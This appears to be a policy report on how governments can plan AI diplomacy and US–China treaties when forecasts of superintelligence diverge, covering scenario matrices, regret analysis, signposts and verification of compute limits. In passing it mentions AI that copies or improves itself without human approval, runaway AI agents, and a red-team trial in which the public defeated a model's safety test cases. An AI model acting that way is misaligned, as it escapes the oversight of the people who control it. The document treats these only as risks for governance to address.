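On balance, the public evidence suggests that the Chinese government has been pursuing AI adoption while some leading Chinese companies pursue AGI. That evidence is a weaker guide to what Chinese leaders believe. They may emphasise adoption because export controls have left them short of chips, and a secret programme would not appear in a State Council plan. They could also change course quickly if they decided the United States was close to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could persuade China to join one.

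Some Chinese experts already take the fast forecast's main danger seriously. In March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin met with Western researchers in Beijing and signed a statement on red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. This is close to the red line that Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but the signatories could not commit their governments.

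### Bargaining when the two sides expect different things

Suppose American leaders come to expect superintelligence within two years and Chinese leaders do not. Fearon's work shows why simply telling Chinese leaders about this expectation may achieve little. A government might make the same claim without believing it, to get a better deal, so its word alone is weak evidence. In July 1914, Russia warned that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but German leaders dismissed such warnings as bluster. Chinese officials could likewise take an American warning about superintelligence as an excuse to keep China behind.

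Washington would be more convincing if it did something that a government trying to win the race would avoid. It could slow its own largest projects or let foreign experts test its unreleased models. It could also share ways to keep AI under control, much as it gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about the locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

Persuading a rival can also be dangerous. Powell notes that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims, because it had learned that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. If Chinese leaders became convinced that an American superintelligence was a year away, they would have more reason to negotiate about control, but China would also be the declining state. Washington would therefore need to offer some protection along with the evidence, such as inspections that let China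 check whether the United States was keeping to a limit.

Different expectations can also make a bargain easier to reach. For example, China might promise to accept a limit on AI research that would begin only if AI reached a stated level by 2030, and that would then cause China a loss of 100 units. If Chinese leaders think there is a 5% chance that AI will reach that level in time, their expected loss is only 5 units. If American leaders think the chance is 50%, they will value the promise at much more than China expects to lose, so both sides could accept the terms.

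The parties would have to set up verification before the limit took effect, so a government that expected slow change would be paying now to prevent a danger it considered remote. It would be more likely to agree if inspectors did not examine ordinary uses of AI. A ban on AI that improves itself without human approval, for example, would interfere much less with China's AI+ programme than a cap on the country's total computing power would.

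## How can governments plan when the forecasts diverge?

A ministry has to decide what its diplomats will do this year even if it can't tell which forecast is right. In his essay for Forethought, Toby Ord describes two common mistakes: planning for whichever credible date is most convenient, and waiting for the experts to agree. Ord thinks they probably won't agree until advanced AI is almost here, when governments will have time only for hurried, blunt measures.

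Officials can also settle on a date without noticing. In a series of RAND exercises, participants advised the US government on how to respond once somebody had developed AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the advice depended on how much time participants thought was left, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its normal procedures.

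### Hedging towards an early date

Ord wants governments to put somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared then. He thinks they currently do too little to prepare for it. He has the opposite worry about AI risk specialists, some of whom may now be counting on an early date instead of hedging.

Slow projects can still be worth starting. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same reasoning applies to training AI inspectors, but the result depends on the forecast. On Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, a five-year project begun in January 2027 would keep only about 46% of its value. A minister who accepted that forecast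 should still choose the project if its value before this discount were more than 2.2 times that of an alternative that took effect at once.

In July 2026, Ord told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that governments should work on treaties and institutions that may take many years to build, while hedging against AI arriving early. Good ideas for verification may also take many years. The United States and the Soviet Union needed a way to prove that they were giving up bombers, and someone eventually suggested cutting the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see the pieces. Ord complains that many people who call AI verification impossible have spent less than a day thinking about it.

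A slow project also has to suit the world as it will be when the project finishes. Ord notes that by 2035 the United States will have held two more presidential elections, different companies may lead in AI, and China will have had 13 years to build its own chip industry in response to export controls. A treaty that relied on counting Nvidia's chips might work well in 2028 but badly in 2035.

A ministry that hedges can easily end up doing a little of everything. Suppose it has ten people for AI and four projects that each need five. If it gives every project two or three people, all four may fail, although it could have completed two. Ord suggests that teams specialise, as long as they don't all prepare for the same timeline. One team can prepare for AI next year and another for AI after 2040. A small ministry may have to leave some of the projects to its allies.

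Specialisation doesn't help when policies conflict. A government can't both publish a model to hedge against slow change and keep it secret to hedge against fast change. It has to find such conflicts in advance and decide which future to favour.

### Eight possible worlds

Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman of Yale Law School designed a way to find them. In their Foreign Affairs article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask three questions. Will AI advance to superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", excellent at some tasks, poor at others and limited overall? Can rivals easily copy each advance? Is China racing to build the most advanced AI? Combining the two possible answers to each question gives eight possible worlds.

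| World | AI becomes | Catching up is | China is | Main advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligent | Hard | Racing | Consider a Manhattan Project for AI, and explore mutual restraint |
| Two | Superintelligent | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, and slow down for safety if necessary |
| Three | Superintelligent | Easy | Racing | Strengthen defences, and keep AI from terrorists and rogue states |
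| Four | Superintelligent | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily, and spread American AI quickly |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety and share the benefits |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Make the spread of American AI central to foreign policy |
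| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the normal choice worldwide |

Sullivan and Feldman give different advice on restraint for World One and World Two. In World One, they suggest that Washington and Beijing might both limit development while they build adequate safety systems. They expect this agreement to be fragile, because the two governments distrust each other, would struggle to verify compliance and could gain a great deal by cheating. In World Two, the United States could slow down on its own, since no rival would be close behind. An American official who expects superintelligence therefore still has to judge China's intentions before choosing between an agreement and unilateral restraint.

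In World Three, China is racing but both countries can easily copy advances. Sullivan and Feldman think a deal would be more viable there than in World One because both governments would fear that the technology would reach terrorists, although it would still be hard to enforce. Easy copying also reduces the reward for racing alone.

If China is emphasising adoption, as its published plans suggest, the United States may be in World Two or World Four. If it is in World Two, its own actions could move it into World One. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. An American Manhattan Project for AI might have the same effect earlier, even though its purpose would be to win a race already under way.

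To use the matrix, officials choose the world they think most likely as a base case. They test each policy against it, and then against the worlds where the country is most exposed, even if those are unlikely. They look for policies that work in several worlds or can be reversed, and identify those that would do damage if the base case were wrong. Export controls on chips, for example, might be harmful in World Seven, where China could get around them and the United States would want its own technology to spread. In World One, however, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten them to the limit of what officials can enforce. A government whose base case was World Seven might therefore relax the controls but keep the staff and legal powers to restore them.

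Sullivan and Feldman also want a plan ready for each world. The National Security Council would test policies against all eight worlds, and intelligence agencies would watch for signs of a shift from one to another and update the odds of each.

The matrix omits dates. World One in 2028 and World One in 2045 share a cell, although a four-year negotiation begun now would finish too late for the first but in time for the second. A ministry could correct this by asking whether superintelligence would arrive before an agreement could take effect. That question would split each of the first four worlds in two, making twelve in all. The matrix also omits how quickly economies adopt AI, so it has no cell for a world in which AI becomes superintelligent but economies change slowly.

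### How planners choose their scenarios

Other planners start with many more futures and reduce them to a few scenarios. In March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop for about 30 security officials, AI researchers and people from industry. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three patterns of competition into 30 possible futures for 2030. They selected five, preferring extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them.

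Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence, and diplomats would have a different aim in each. If two or more rivals control superintelligent systems, governments need to prevent a war between them. If one actor controls the only such system, other countries need assurance that it will serve everyone. If nobody could control such a system, governments need to stop anyone from building it. All three aims require cooperation between the countries that host the leading AI companies. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that if the United States and China are unwilling to cooperate, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements that the two could join later.

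The Centre for Future Generations began its scenarios with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The answers can combine in 512 ways. The centre used its judgement to discard many of these combinations, grouped the rest, and wrote five scenarios with two endings each.

In one ending, China encircles Taiwan in 2028, and the two governments avoid nuclear war by agreeing to pause some military AI programmes. Neither can check that the other has paused, because nobody has kept a register of AI chips or can find small underground data centres. The European Union and several neutral countries have to improvise inspections. A ministry could use this fictional story as a list of things to prepare before a crisis.

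British officials already use a set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its five scenarios range from a slowdown to a take-off and assume no response from the British government, so that departments can test their own policies. The set updates one from 2023, for which experts voted on a shortlist.

| Planners | Questions | Possible futures | Scenarios kept | How they chose |
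|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and Feldman | 3 | 8 | 8 | Kept them all |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | 3 | 30 | 5 | Preferred neglected extremes |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 512 | 5, with two endings each | Judged plausibility and relevance to policy |
| Government Office for Science, 2023 set | 5 | 32 | 5 | Removed implausible futures, then held an expert vote |

Any of these planners might have discarded the future that happens. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it doubted that AI would otherwise become a national security priority. This excluded 128 of its 512 combinations. Sullivan and Feldman kept two similar worlds, Five and Seven. The centre also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models cause no large-scale harm, because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers,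 not because it thought these futures were unlikely. A ministry that used only the centre's scenarios would plan for the dangers of open models but not for their benefits.

A set of scenarios is also a poor guide to probability. Superintelligence appears in 60% of CIGI's scenarios because the planners were looking for extreme cases. The Government Office for Science declines to give probabilities.

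Extreme scenarios can be useful. In its "Take-off" scenario, finished in April 2025, the Centre for Future Generations imagined that by mid-2026 AI would double the pace of algorithmic research and make overall progress 1.5 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was similar. In the centre's "Plateau" scenario, progress had slowed by late 2026. A ministry that dismissed "Take-off" as science fiction would have ignored the scenario that came closer on this point.

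In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) identify two conditions that must hold in any future for people to benefit from AI. People must be able to live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and rival powers need security arrangements stable enough for anyone to build such a world. Each condition depends on the other. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the framework as centred on "agency and optionality", which means keeping humanity able to choose its own course.

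Both camps could accept these conditions without agreeing on a date, and encouragingly, a Chinese university found the framework useful. But the conditions are too broad to settle how a minister should spend next year's budget. To decide that, a ministry has to compare particular plans.

### Testing a plan against many futures

Planners speak of "deep uncertainty" when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or how the system works. Lempert and Popper helped develop a method for it, called robust decision making, at RAND in the early 1990s. They had been working separately on climate change and on eastern European countries' move from communism to market economies.

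Analysts usually estimate the most likely future and then look for the best policy for it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) reverses the order. People propose a plan, and a computer calculates how it would perform under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions. Analysts look for what the failures have in common, and people revise the plan and repeat the test. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes this as using computers to improve decisions rather than predictions.

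A ministry could test a proposed AI treaty by varying when AI arrives, how long negotiations take, how willing China is to sign and how often inspectors miss violations. Five values for each would give 625 scenarios. Suppose the treaty failed mainly when negotiations took more than three years and AI arrived before 2031. The ministry could then try to shorten the negotiations, for example by building the inspection system during the talks, without first settling when AI will arrive.

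The method's results are only as reliable as the model behind them. Engineers understand how water moves through a reservoir, but nobody has a tested model of how the Chinese government would respond to an American offer. A ministry may therefore learn as much from a careful workshop as from thousands of computer runs. It is useful to ask what would make a plan fail, and the policies that both camps support in Asterisk are good candidates for that test.

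Governments also have a political reason to avoid relying on a single forecast. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that advice based on predictions can undermine trust when uncertainty is deep.

### Plans that change with the evidence

Some plans need to change as evidence comes in. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a handbook of planning methods, includes two kinds of adaptive planning, in which planners take some steps now, prepare others for later, and decide in advance which observations would lead them to act.

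London's flood defences are a good example. The Environment Agency expects the Thames Barrier to protect the city until about 2070, but wants a decision by 2040 on what will replace it, because planning and construction would take so long. In the meantime it monitors sea level and other conditions, and can bring the decision forward if the water rises faster than expected.

The same reasoning shows which AI agreements can wait for a warning. Suppose that AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and that time horizons double every four months. If an agreement takes a year, governments need three doublings of warning, so they must start when the horizon reaches 20 hours. If it takes four years, they need twelve doublings, so they should have started when the horizon was a little over two minutes, a level that AI passed years ago.

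Governments can therefore prepare a short agreement and hold it until a signpost appears, but they have to start verification research and work on slow-to-negotiate treaties before then. RAND's *Research and Commentary* makes a similar point by comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, where strategy had time to adapt after the first weapons appeared. AGI may not allow that time, so the United States and its rivals may need to secure their freedom of action in advance. Frelinger and Mueller also make it a goal to keep as many long-term options open as possible, whatever course AGI takes.

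### Comparing policies by regret

A simple example shows how a ministry could choose without agreeing on a forecast. It has three policies to consider:

- An emergency treaty drive puts nearly all its effort into strict limits as soon as possible.
- No talks leaves its diplomats free for other work.
- Staged diplomacy starts with modest agreements and prepares stronger ones for use if the evidence changes.

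The table gives invented payoffs for a fast world and a slow world. A policy's regret in each world is the difference between its payoff and the best available payoff in that world.

| Policy | Payoff in a fast world | Payoff in a slow world | Regret in a fast world | Regret in a slow world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency treaty drive | 60 | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| No talks | 0 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
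| Staged diplomacy | 45 | 65 | 15 | 5 | 15 |

Staged diplomacy has a largest regret of only 15, though it is not the best policy in either world. A minister who wants to avoid a serious mistake would choose it without having to estimate how likely each world is.

Probabilities give the same answer over a wide range. If p is the chance of a fast world, the expected payoffs are

emergency drive: 40 + 20p

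no talks: 70 − 70p

staged diplomacy: 65 − 20p.

Staged diplomacy has the highest expected payoff when p is between 10% and 62.5%. If a fast world means that AI arrives before January 2032, Ord's forecast puts p at about 20% and Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast puts it at about 54%, so people who disagree strongly about timelines could support the same policy. The November 2026 forecast from Kokotajlo's group puts p at roughly 64% or more, which favours the emergency drive. But much of that probability falls before 2028, which may be too soon for even an emergency drive to produce a working treaty. In that case, the drive's payoff would be lower than 60.

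The case for staged diplomacy depends heavily on how well it works in a fast world. If the stronger agreements are not ready when governments need them, for example because a ministry prepared only the first stage, its payoff there might fall from 45 to 20. Its largest regret would then be 40, compared with 30 for the emergency drive, which would be the safer choice. Staged diplomacy would have the highest expected payoff only when p was between 20% and about 38%.

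If a minister chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest, removing one option can change which of the others is chosen. Suppose staged diplomacy is worth 32 in a fast world, so its largest regret is 28, slightly below the emergency drive's 30. If the minister then rules out the option of holding no talks, the best remaining payoff in the slow world falls from 70 to 65. The emergency drive's largest regret falls to 25, and it becomes the choice under this rule, even though neither policy's payoffs have changed. A small difference in regret should therefore not decide the policy on its own.

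*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines another rule, robust satisficing, which favours policies that do well enough across many futures. In the original example, if the threshold for "good enough" is a payoff of 45, only staged diplomacy passes in both worlds. If the threshold is 40, the emergency drive passes too, and if it is 50, no policy does. Ministers would have to agree on a threshold, which may be easier than agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.

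### Small chances of disaster

Very bad outcomes can dominate this kind of calculation, even when they are unlikely. If the payoff from no talks in the fast world were −10,000 instead of 0, staged diplomacy would have a higher expected payoff than no talks even if the chance of a fast world were only about one in 2,000. By the same reasoning, anyone who could describe a terrible enough disaster could dictate policy. Minimising regret doesn't solve this problem, because it gives an absurd disaster the same weight as a likely one.

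Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments not to have plans. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which had the slowest forecast in the earlier comparison, gave about a 7% chance by January 2031. But fast AI progress might not lead to disaster, and diplomacy might not prevent one. If there is a 7% chance of AGI, a 10% chance that it leads to catastrophe, and a 10% chance that an agreement would prevent that catastrophe, the chance that the agreement makes the difference is only 0.07%.

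That could still justify substantial work if the catastrophe were bad enough. But forceful policies also carry small chances of disaster. If threats made to enforce an emergency treaty raised the chance of nuclear war by 0.1 percentage points, they could cancel the benefit. A small, poorly understood risk is a better reason for cheap, reversible measures and research to improve the estimate than for a policy that creates large risks of its own. Cass-Beggs and da Mota used their 5% figure to argue for the modest goal of being prepared.

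### Signposts that would change a decision

A signpost is worth watching only if it could change what a government does. Suppose a minister gives a fast world a 30% chance and favours staged diplomacy. One possible signpost would appear in 80% of fast worlds and 20% of slow ones. If it appears, the chance of a fast world rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%,

which is just enough to favour the emergency drive. If it fails to appear, the chance falls to just under 10%, and having no talks becomes slightly better. A weaker signpost, which appears in 60% of fast worlds and 40% of slow ones, would move the chance to 39% or 22%. The minister would keep the same policy either way, so there would be little point in paying for the information.

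Participants in a Federation of American Scientists (2026) workshop argued that benchmarks are a poor way to judge strategic risk. They preferred to watch for systems that automate much of AI research, work on their own for long periods or affect military outcomes. Sullivan and Feldman would add how quickly rivals copy advances and how Chinese investment changes. The table lists signposts based on these ideas, with illustrative thresholds that each government would have to replace with its own.

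| Signpost | Threshold | Decision it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI progress inside leading companies, including unreleased models | At least double the earlier pace at two companies for six months | Move senior diplomats from long treaty texts to agreements that can take effect within months |
| Who directs AI research | AI sets research priorities and people only approve them | Ask leaders to adopt limits that negotiators have already drafted |
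| Time rivals need to match a new model | Less than three months | Spend less effort on export controls and more on shared defences |
| China's largest training projects | A state programme on the scale of the leading American companies | Stop relying on unilateral restraint and seek mutual limits |
| Verification trials | Inspectors reliably find training runs that a test team has hidden | Open negotiations on binding limits |
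| Harm from AI agents | An agent causes serious damage in another country | Propose the prepared text within weeks, while leaders are paying attention |
| Productivity in ordinary firms | Growth one percentage point above its usual rate for two years | Move staff to agreements on trade, jobs and technical standards |
| A lasting slowdown | The pace returns to its earlier level for two generations of models | Let emergency measures expire, but continue verification research |

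Governments cannot observe the first two signposts from outside, since companies may keep their best models to themselves. A ministry needs inspectors or legal reporting duties before it can rely on these signposts. Without them, it should treat the absence of a warning as weak evidence. In the example above, if companies hid the signpost in half of the fast worlds where it would have appeared, its absence would lower the chance of a fast world only to about 24%. The minister should then continue with staged diplomacy.

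Rivals may also hide what they are doing, especially if they know which thresholds would provoke a response. A government can publish the thresholds it wants others to respect and keep secret those that guide its own preparations. For each signpost, it should name an official who reports on fixed dates and must explain in writing any decision not to act. Otherwise, officials who dislike a result could put off acting by asking for more data.

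## Which agreements are useful under both forecasts?

Incident channels, common testing methods and research on verification are worth having whichever forecast is right. Strict limits on AI training are riskier, because they could prevent a catastrophe if superintelligence is a few years away but would give up a great deal if change takes decades. Governments can reduce that risk by adding review dates, an end date or a trigger clause, which takes effect only when a stated event or measurement occurs.

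Four tests help compare the designs: an agreement's lead time, how useful it would be if superintelligence were years away, how useful it would be if change took decades, and what would be lost if the forecast behind it were wrong.

### Quick and cheap measures

Governments can set up an incident channel, like the one the United States announced with China in 2026, within months. If superintelligence arrives within years, the channel might stop a government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. Officials would still use it for ordinary accidents if the transformation takes decades. But a channel doesn't restrict AI development, and it works only if both sides agree on what they have to report.

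They therefore need a shared vocabulary. People argue about what "AGI" means, so a definition works better if it refers to something an inspector can count. Such a definition still has to be drafted carefully. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting the operations that a company uses to train a model, but chips can do more operations per second with less precise numbers. The draft uses either the raw total or the total converted to a standard precision, whichever is higher, so a company can't lower its count by changing the number format.

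Short promises about conduct can also be useful. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* describes a joint statement in which the two countries' presidents pledged to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can easily check the other's compliance, but both have reason to keep the promise even if AI stays mediocre. Scher and colleagues also suggest a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. This promise would be weaker because a government can deny responsibility for an attack.

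Scher and colleagues also want the United States and China to agree on how to test whether openly published models help people make biological weapons. Friedman criticises more ambitious treaties in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* but recommends joint tests for catastrophic abilities. Testers can share a method without sharing the dangerous answers it produces.

Later, governments could tell each other before they start their largest training runs, and exchange confidential lists of data centres every year. This would be riskier, because the lists would also help a rival choose targets for sabotage.

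### Preparation that shortens later talks

Inspectors would have to find AI chips and then work out what they were being used for. The largest data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a small city and their power lines are visible in satellite images. Inspectors could trace many other chips through sales records. Smuggled chips are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues estimate that China already has between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s.

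*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to check what chips are doing. Devices called network taps capture the data passing between the chips, and the system commits to a record that nobody can alter later. Inspectors then choose parts of the record at random and examine them in an isolated facility, where they can repeat the computations and compare the results.

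They don't need to check everything. If 1% of the records contain forbidden work, a random sample of 300 has a

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 26%, but the operator is also doing a tenth as much forbidden work.

In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya says engineers don't yet know whether a signal will need amplifying after a tap splits it, or how quickly factories could make enough taps. Cankaya recommends starting with a demonstration in a data centre that only runs finished models.

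*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that inspectors could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post, says the technology could be ready in one to two years. This seems optimistic, since Friedman reports that the plan's own assessment lists core parts of the work as behind schedule or not started. The initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo.

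If governments sign a treaty before these methods work, they may have to use cruder ones. Article VII of the treaty proposed in *If Anyone Builds It* would make operators switch off any chips whose use inspectors couldn't verify. Better methods would let hospitals and businesses keep using AI under a treaty, so the research is a good investment even for a government that thinks a treaty is unlikely.

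Draft texts take even fewer resources to prepare, but they go out of date quickly. Finke suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks matter most and how to address them. The answers would probably conflict at first, but negotiators would know before talks began where the two countries disagree.

### Treaties that governments can adjust

Governments can sign a general framework and add limits through later protocols, as they did to protect the ozone layer. Scher and colleagues expect AI to need several agreements, just as separate treaties set up nuclear inspections, restricted the spread of nuclear weapons and cut stockpiles. A framework might begin with a duty to report large data centres. Adding limits later works well if change is slow but may be too late if it is fast, so negotiators should draft the first protocol alongside the framework.

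Any limit on training compute will need frequent changes, because algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. After three years, a run of 10^24 operations would produce a model as capable as one that took 2.7 × 10^25 at the start. A treaty could automatically lower its threshold by two-thirds every year, but progress isn't that steady. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, brought about two years' worth of efficiency gains at once.

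Scher and colleagues' draft therefore lets the head of a technical agency change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A false alarm would delay companies by a month. The draft also requires a full review every three years, which Scher and colleagues think may not be often enough.

### MIRI's agreement

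Scher and colleagues wrote their proposal at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. The rules for a training run would depend on its size:

- Countries would ban any run above 10^24 operations.
- For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to give written approval, and the company could use only methods from an approved list.
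- A run below 10^22 would need no permission.

The ban's threshold would be lower than the 3 × 10^24 operations that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. People could keep using existing models, but companies could train them only a little further. The agency could make exceptions for safe uses, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

Like the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It*, the agreement would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored buildings, starting with the largest. The table shows how long each group would take to perform 10^24 operations at full speed.

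| Size of group, in H100s | Time to reach the banned level | When monitoring would begin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Within 2 years |

Under this timetable, inspectors would reach each group before it could finish a banned run begun on the first day. However, the treaty text conflicts with the timetable because it sets a 120-day deadline for every group.

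A cap on computing power would not be enough, because algorithms would keep improving. At the current pace, a model that took 10^26 operations to train would take 10^24 about four years later. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into more capable general AI. They think inspectors could enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

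The United States and China would run the agreement, and each could veto any change. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, a company elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would therefore press all others to join, with sanctions if necessary, and would disrupt a dangerous project if sanctions failed. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large groups of AI chips.

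Of the three proposals, this one offers the strongest protection if superintelligence is close. But Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet have the political will for it, and that new methods could make it less effective before that changes. If change is slow, the agreement could hold back useful AI for decades to prevent a danger that was still distant.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a world in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

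The two governments would first jointly control the supply of new chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would then trace existing chips and move nearly all of them into data centres that each country's auditors could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. A rival that trained a military AI on the other 1.5% would supposedly need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

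That estimate depends on how much computing power superintelligence requires, which nobody knows. At full speed, 10,000 hidden H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in a year, roughly 300 times the limit in MIRI's agreement.

Unlike MIRI's agreement, Plan A lets AI keep improving. Both countries would raise a ceiling on AI ability at the same pace, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts. They would use those AI systems to find out how to build superintelligence safely. Companies would have to publish their research, so that outsiders could check it and competitors could catch up. *Introducing Plan A* warns against going too slowly, because the deal might collapse and better technology would make hidden projects easier.

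The collapse of such a deal could be dangerous, because the world would have many more chips than when the deal began and a new race would go faster. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal breaks down, countries should destroy the data centres they have built since it began. According to Friedman, the plan would make this threat credible by putting Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. He objects that facilities designed to be easy to destroy might tempt a government to attack them during a false alarm.

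Friedman mainly objects that inspections can't make an unattractive bargain attractive. China would gain access to American research and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the agreement as containment.

Kokotajlo partly answers this by recommending that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He thinks Chinese progress depends so heavily on American progress that both would slow down. If he is wrong, the United States would lose some of its lead before China had promised anything.

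The people who wrote Plan A don't expect it to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report that they put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, and Friedman cites individual estimates of 3–15%.

### When should limits end?

MIRI's agreement has no end date, while Finke's limits would last for a fixed period of five years. If countries hadn't agreed by then on conditions for relaxing the limits, they could extend them for two years or let them end.

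Under MIRI's agreement, the limits stay in force unless the United States and China both agree to relax them, so either country can keep them indefinitely. Under Finke's, the limits end unless countries agree to extend them, so one country can end them by refusing. A minister who fears that superintelligence will arrive soon has reason to prefer MIRI's rule, while one who expects slow change has reason to prefer Finke's.

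Finke compares seven kinds of condition for relaxing limits:

| Condition | Tracks the real risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Successful precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No recent AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
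| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Countries set the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress on safety is the condition that best tracks the risk, but governments would struggle to define it. They could, for example, require an AI system to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful answers. Finke describes a trial in which nobody defeated all ten test cases in about 3,000 hours of effort. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated all ten within five days.

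A fixed period also helps because agreements often don't last. Friedman reports that Plan A gives its agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and an agreement would have a 72% chance of lasting five years without either. But five years may be too short to make superintelligence safe, and Kokotajlo isn't sure that even ten would be enough.

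### How the designs compare

The ratings below are rough judgements based on the lead times in earlier sections.

| Design | Lead time | If superintelligence is years away | If change takes decades | Cost if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel and shared vocabulary | Months | Prevents misunderstandings but doesn't slow a race | Helps with ordinary accidents | Very low |
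| Common testing methods | Months to a year | Give earlier warning | Improve ordinary safety standards | Low |
| Verification research and draft texts | One year to several | Shorten talks, if ready in time | Need updating, but keep options open | Low compared with AI spending |
| Framework with later protocols | Two to five years | Helps only if the first protocol comes quickly | Works well | Moderate |
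| Limits with a trigger clause | Several years | Work if the trigger is early enough | May never take effect | Inspections, and possible false alarms |
| Finke's temporary limits | Several years | Buy five to seven years | Slow progress for a few years | High, but temporary |
| Plan A | About three years in the scenario | Slows progress and spreads control | Requires costly inspections for little gain | High, especially for the leading country |
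| MIRI's agreement | Several years | Offers the strongest protection | Could hold back AI for decades | Very high and hard to reverse |

The designs near the top of the table are useful under both forecasts but do little to stop a company from building superintelligence. Those near the bottom might prevent that, but only if governments complete them in time. A trigger clause seems to avoid this tradeoff, because governments could agree on strict limits now and apply them only when needed.

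### Can governments measure a trigger in time?

A trigger has to leave time to act, as in the earlier example where AI became dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours. If danger begins at H hours, horizons double every D months, and governments need T months to measure the trigger, agree that it has occurred and enforce the limit, the trigger can be no higher than

H × 2^(−T/D).

METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If governments then took a month to accept the result and another 120 days to bring chips under control, T would be about seven and a half months. If inspectors were already in place and the chips were already registered, T might be only two months. The table shows the highest workable trigger if danger begins at 160 hours.

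| Time governments need | Horizons double every four months | Horizons double every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 7½ months | 44 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 months | 113 hours | 80 hours |

The best models had already passed 12 hours by May 2026. A government that starts unprepared and wants to allow for faster progress is therefore too late to use this trigger. With preparation, it could wait for much stronger evidence before acting.

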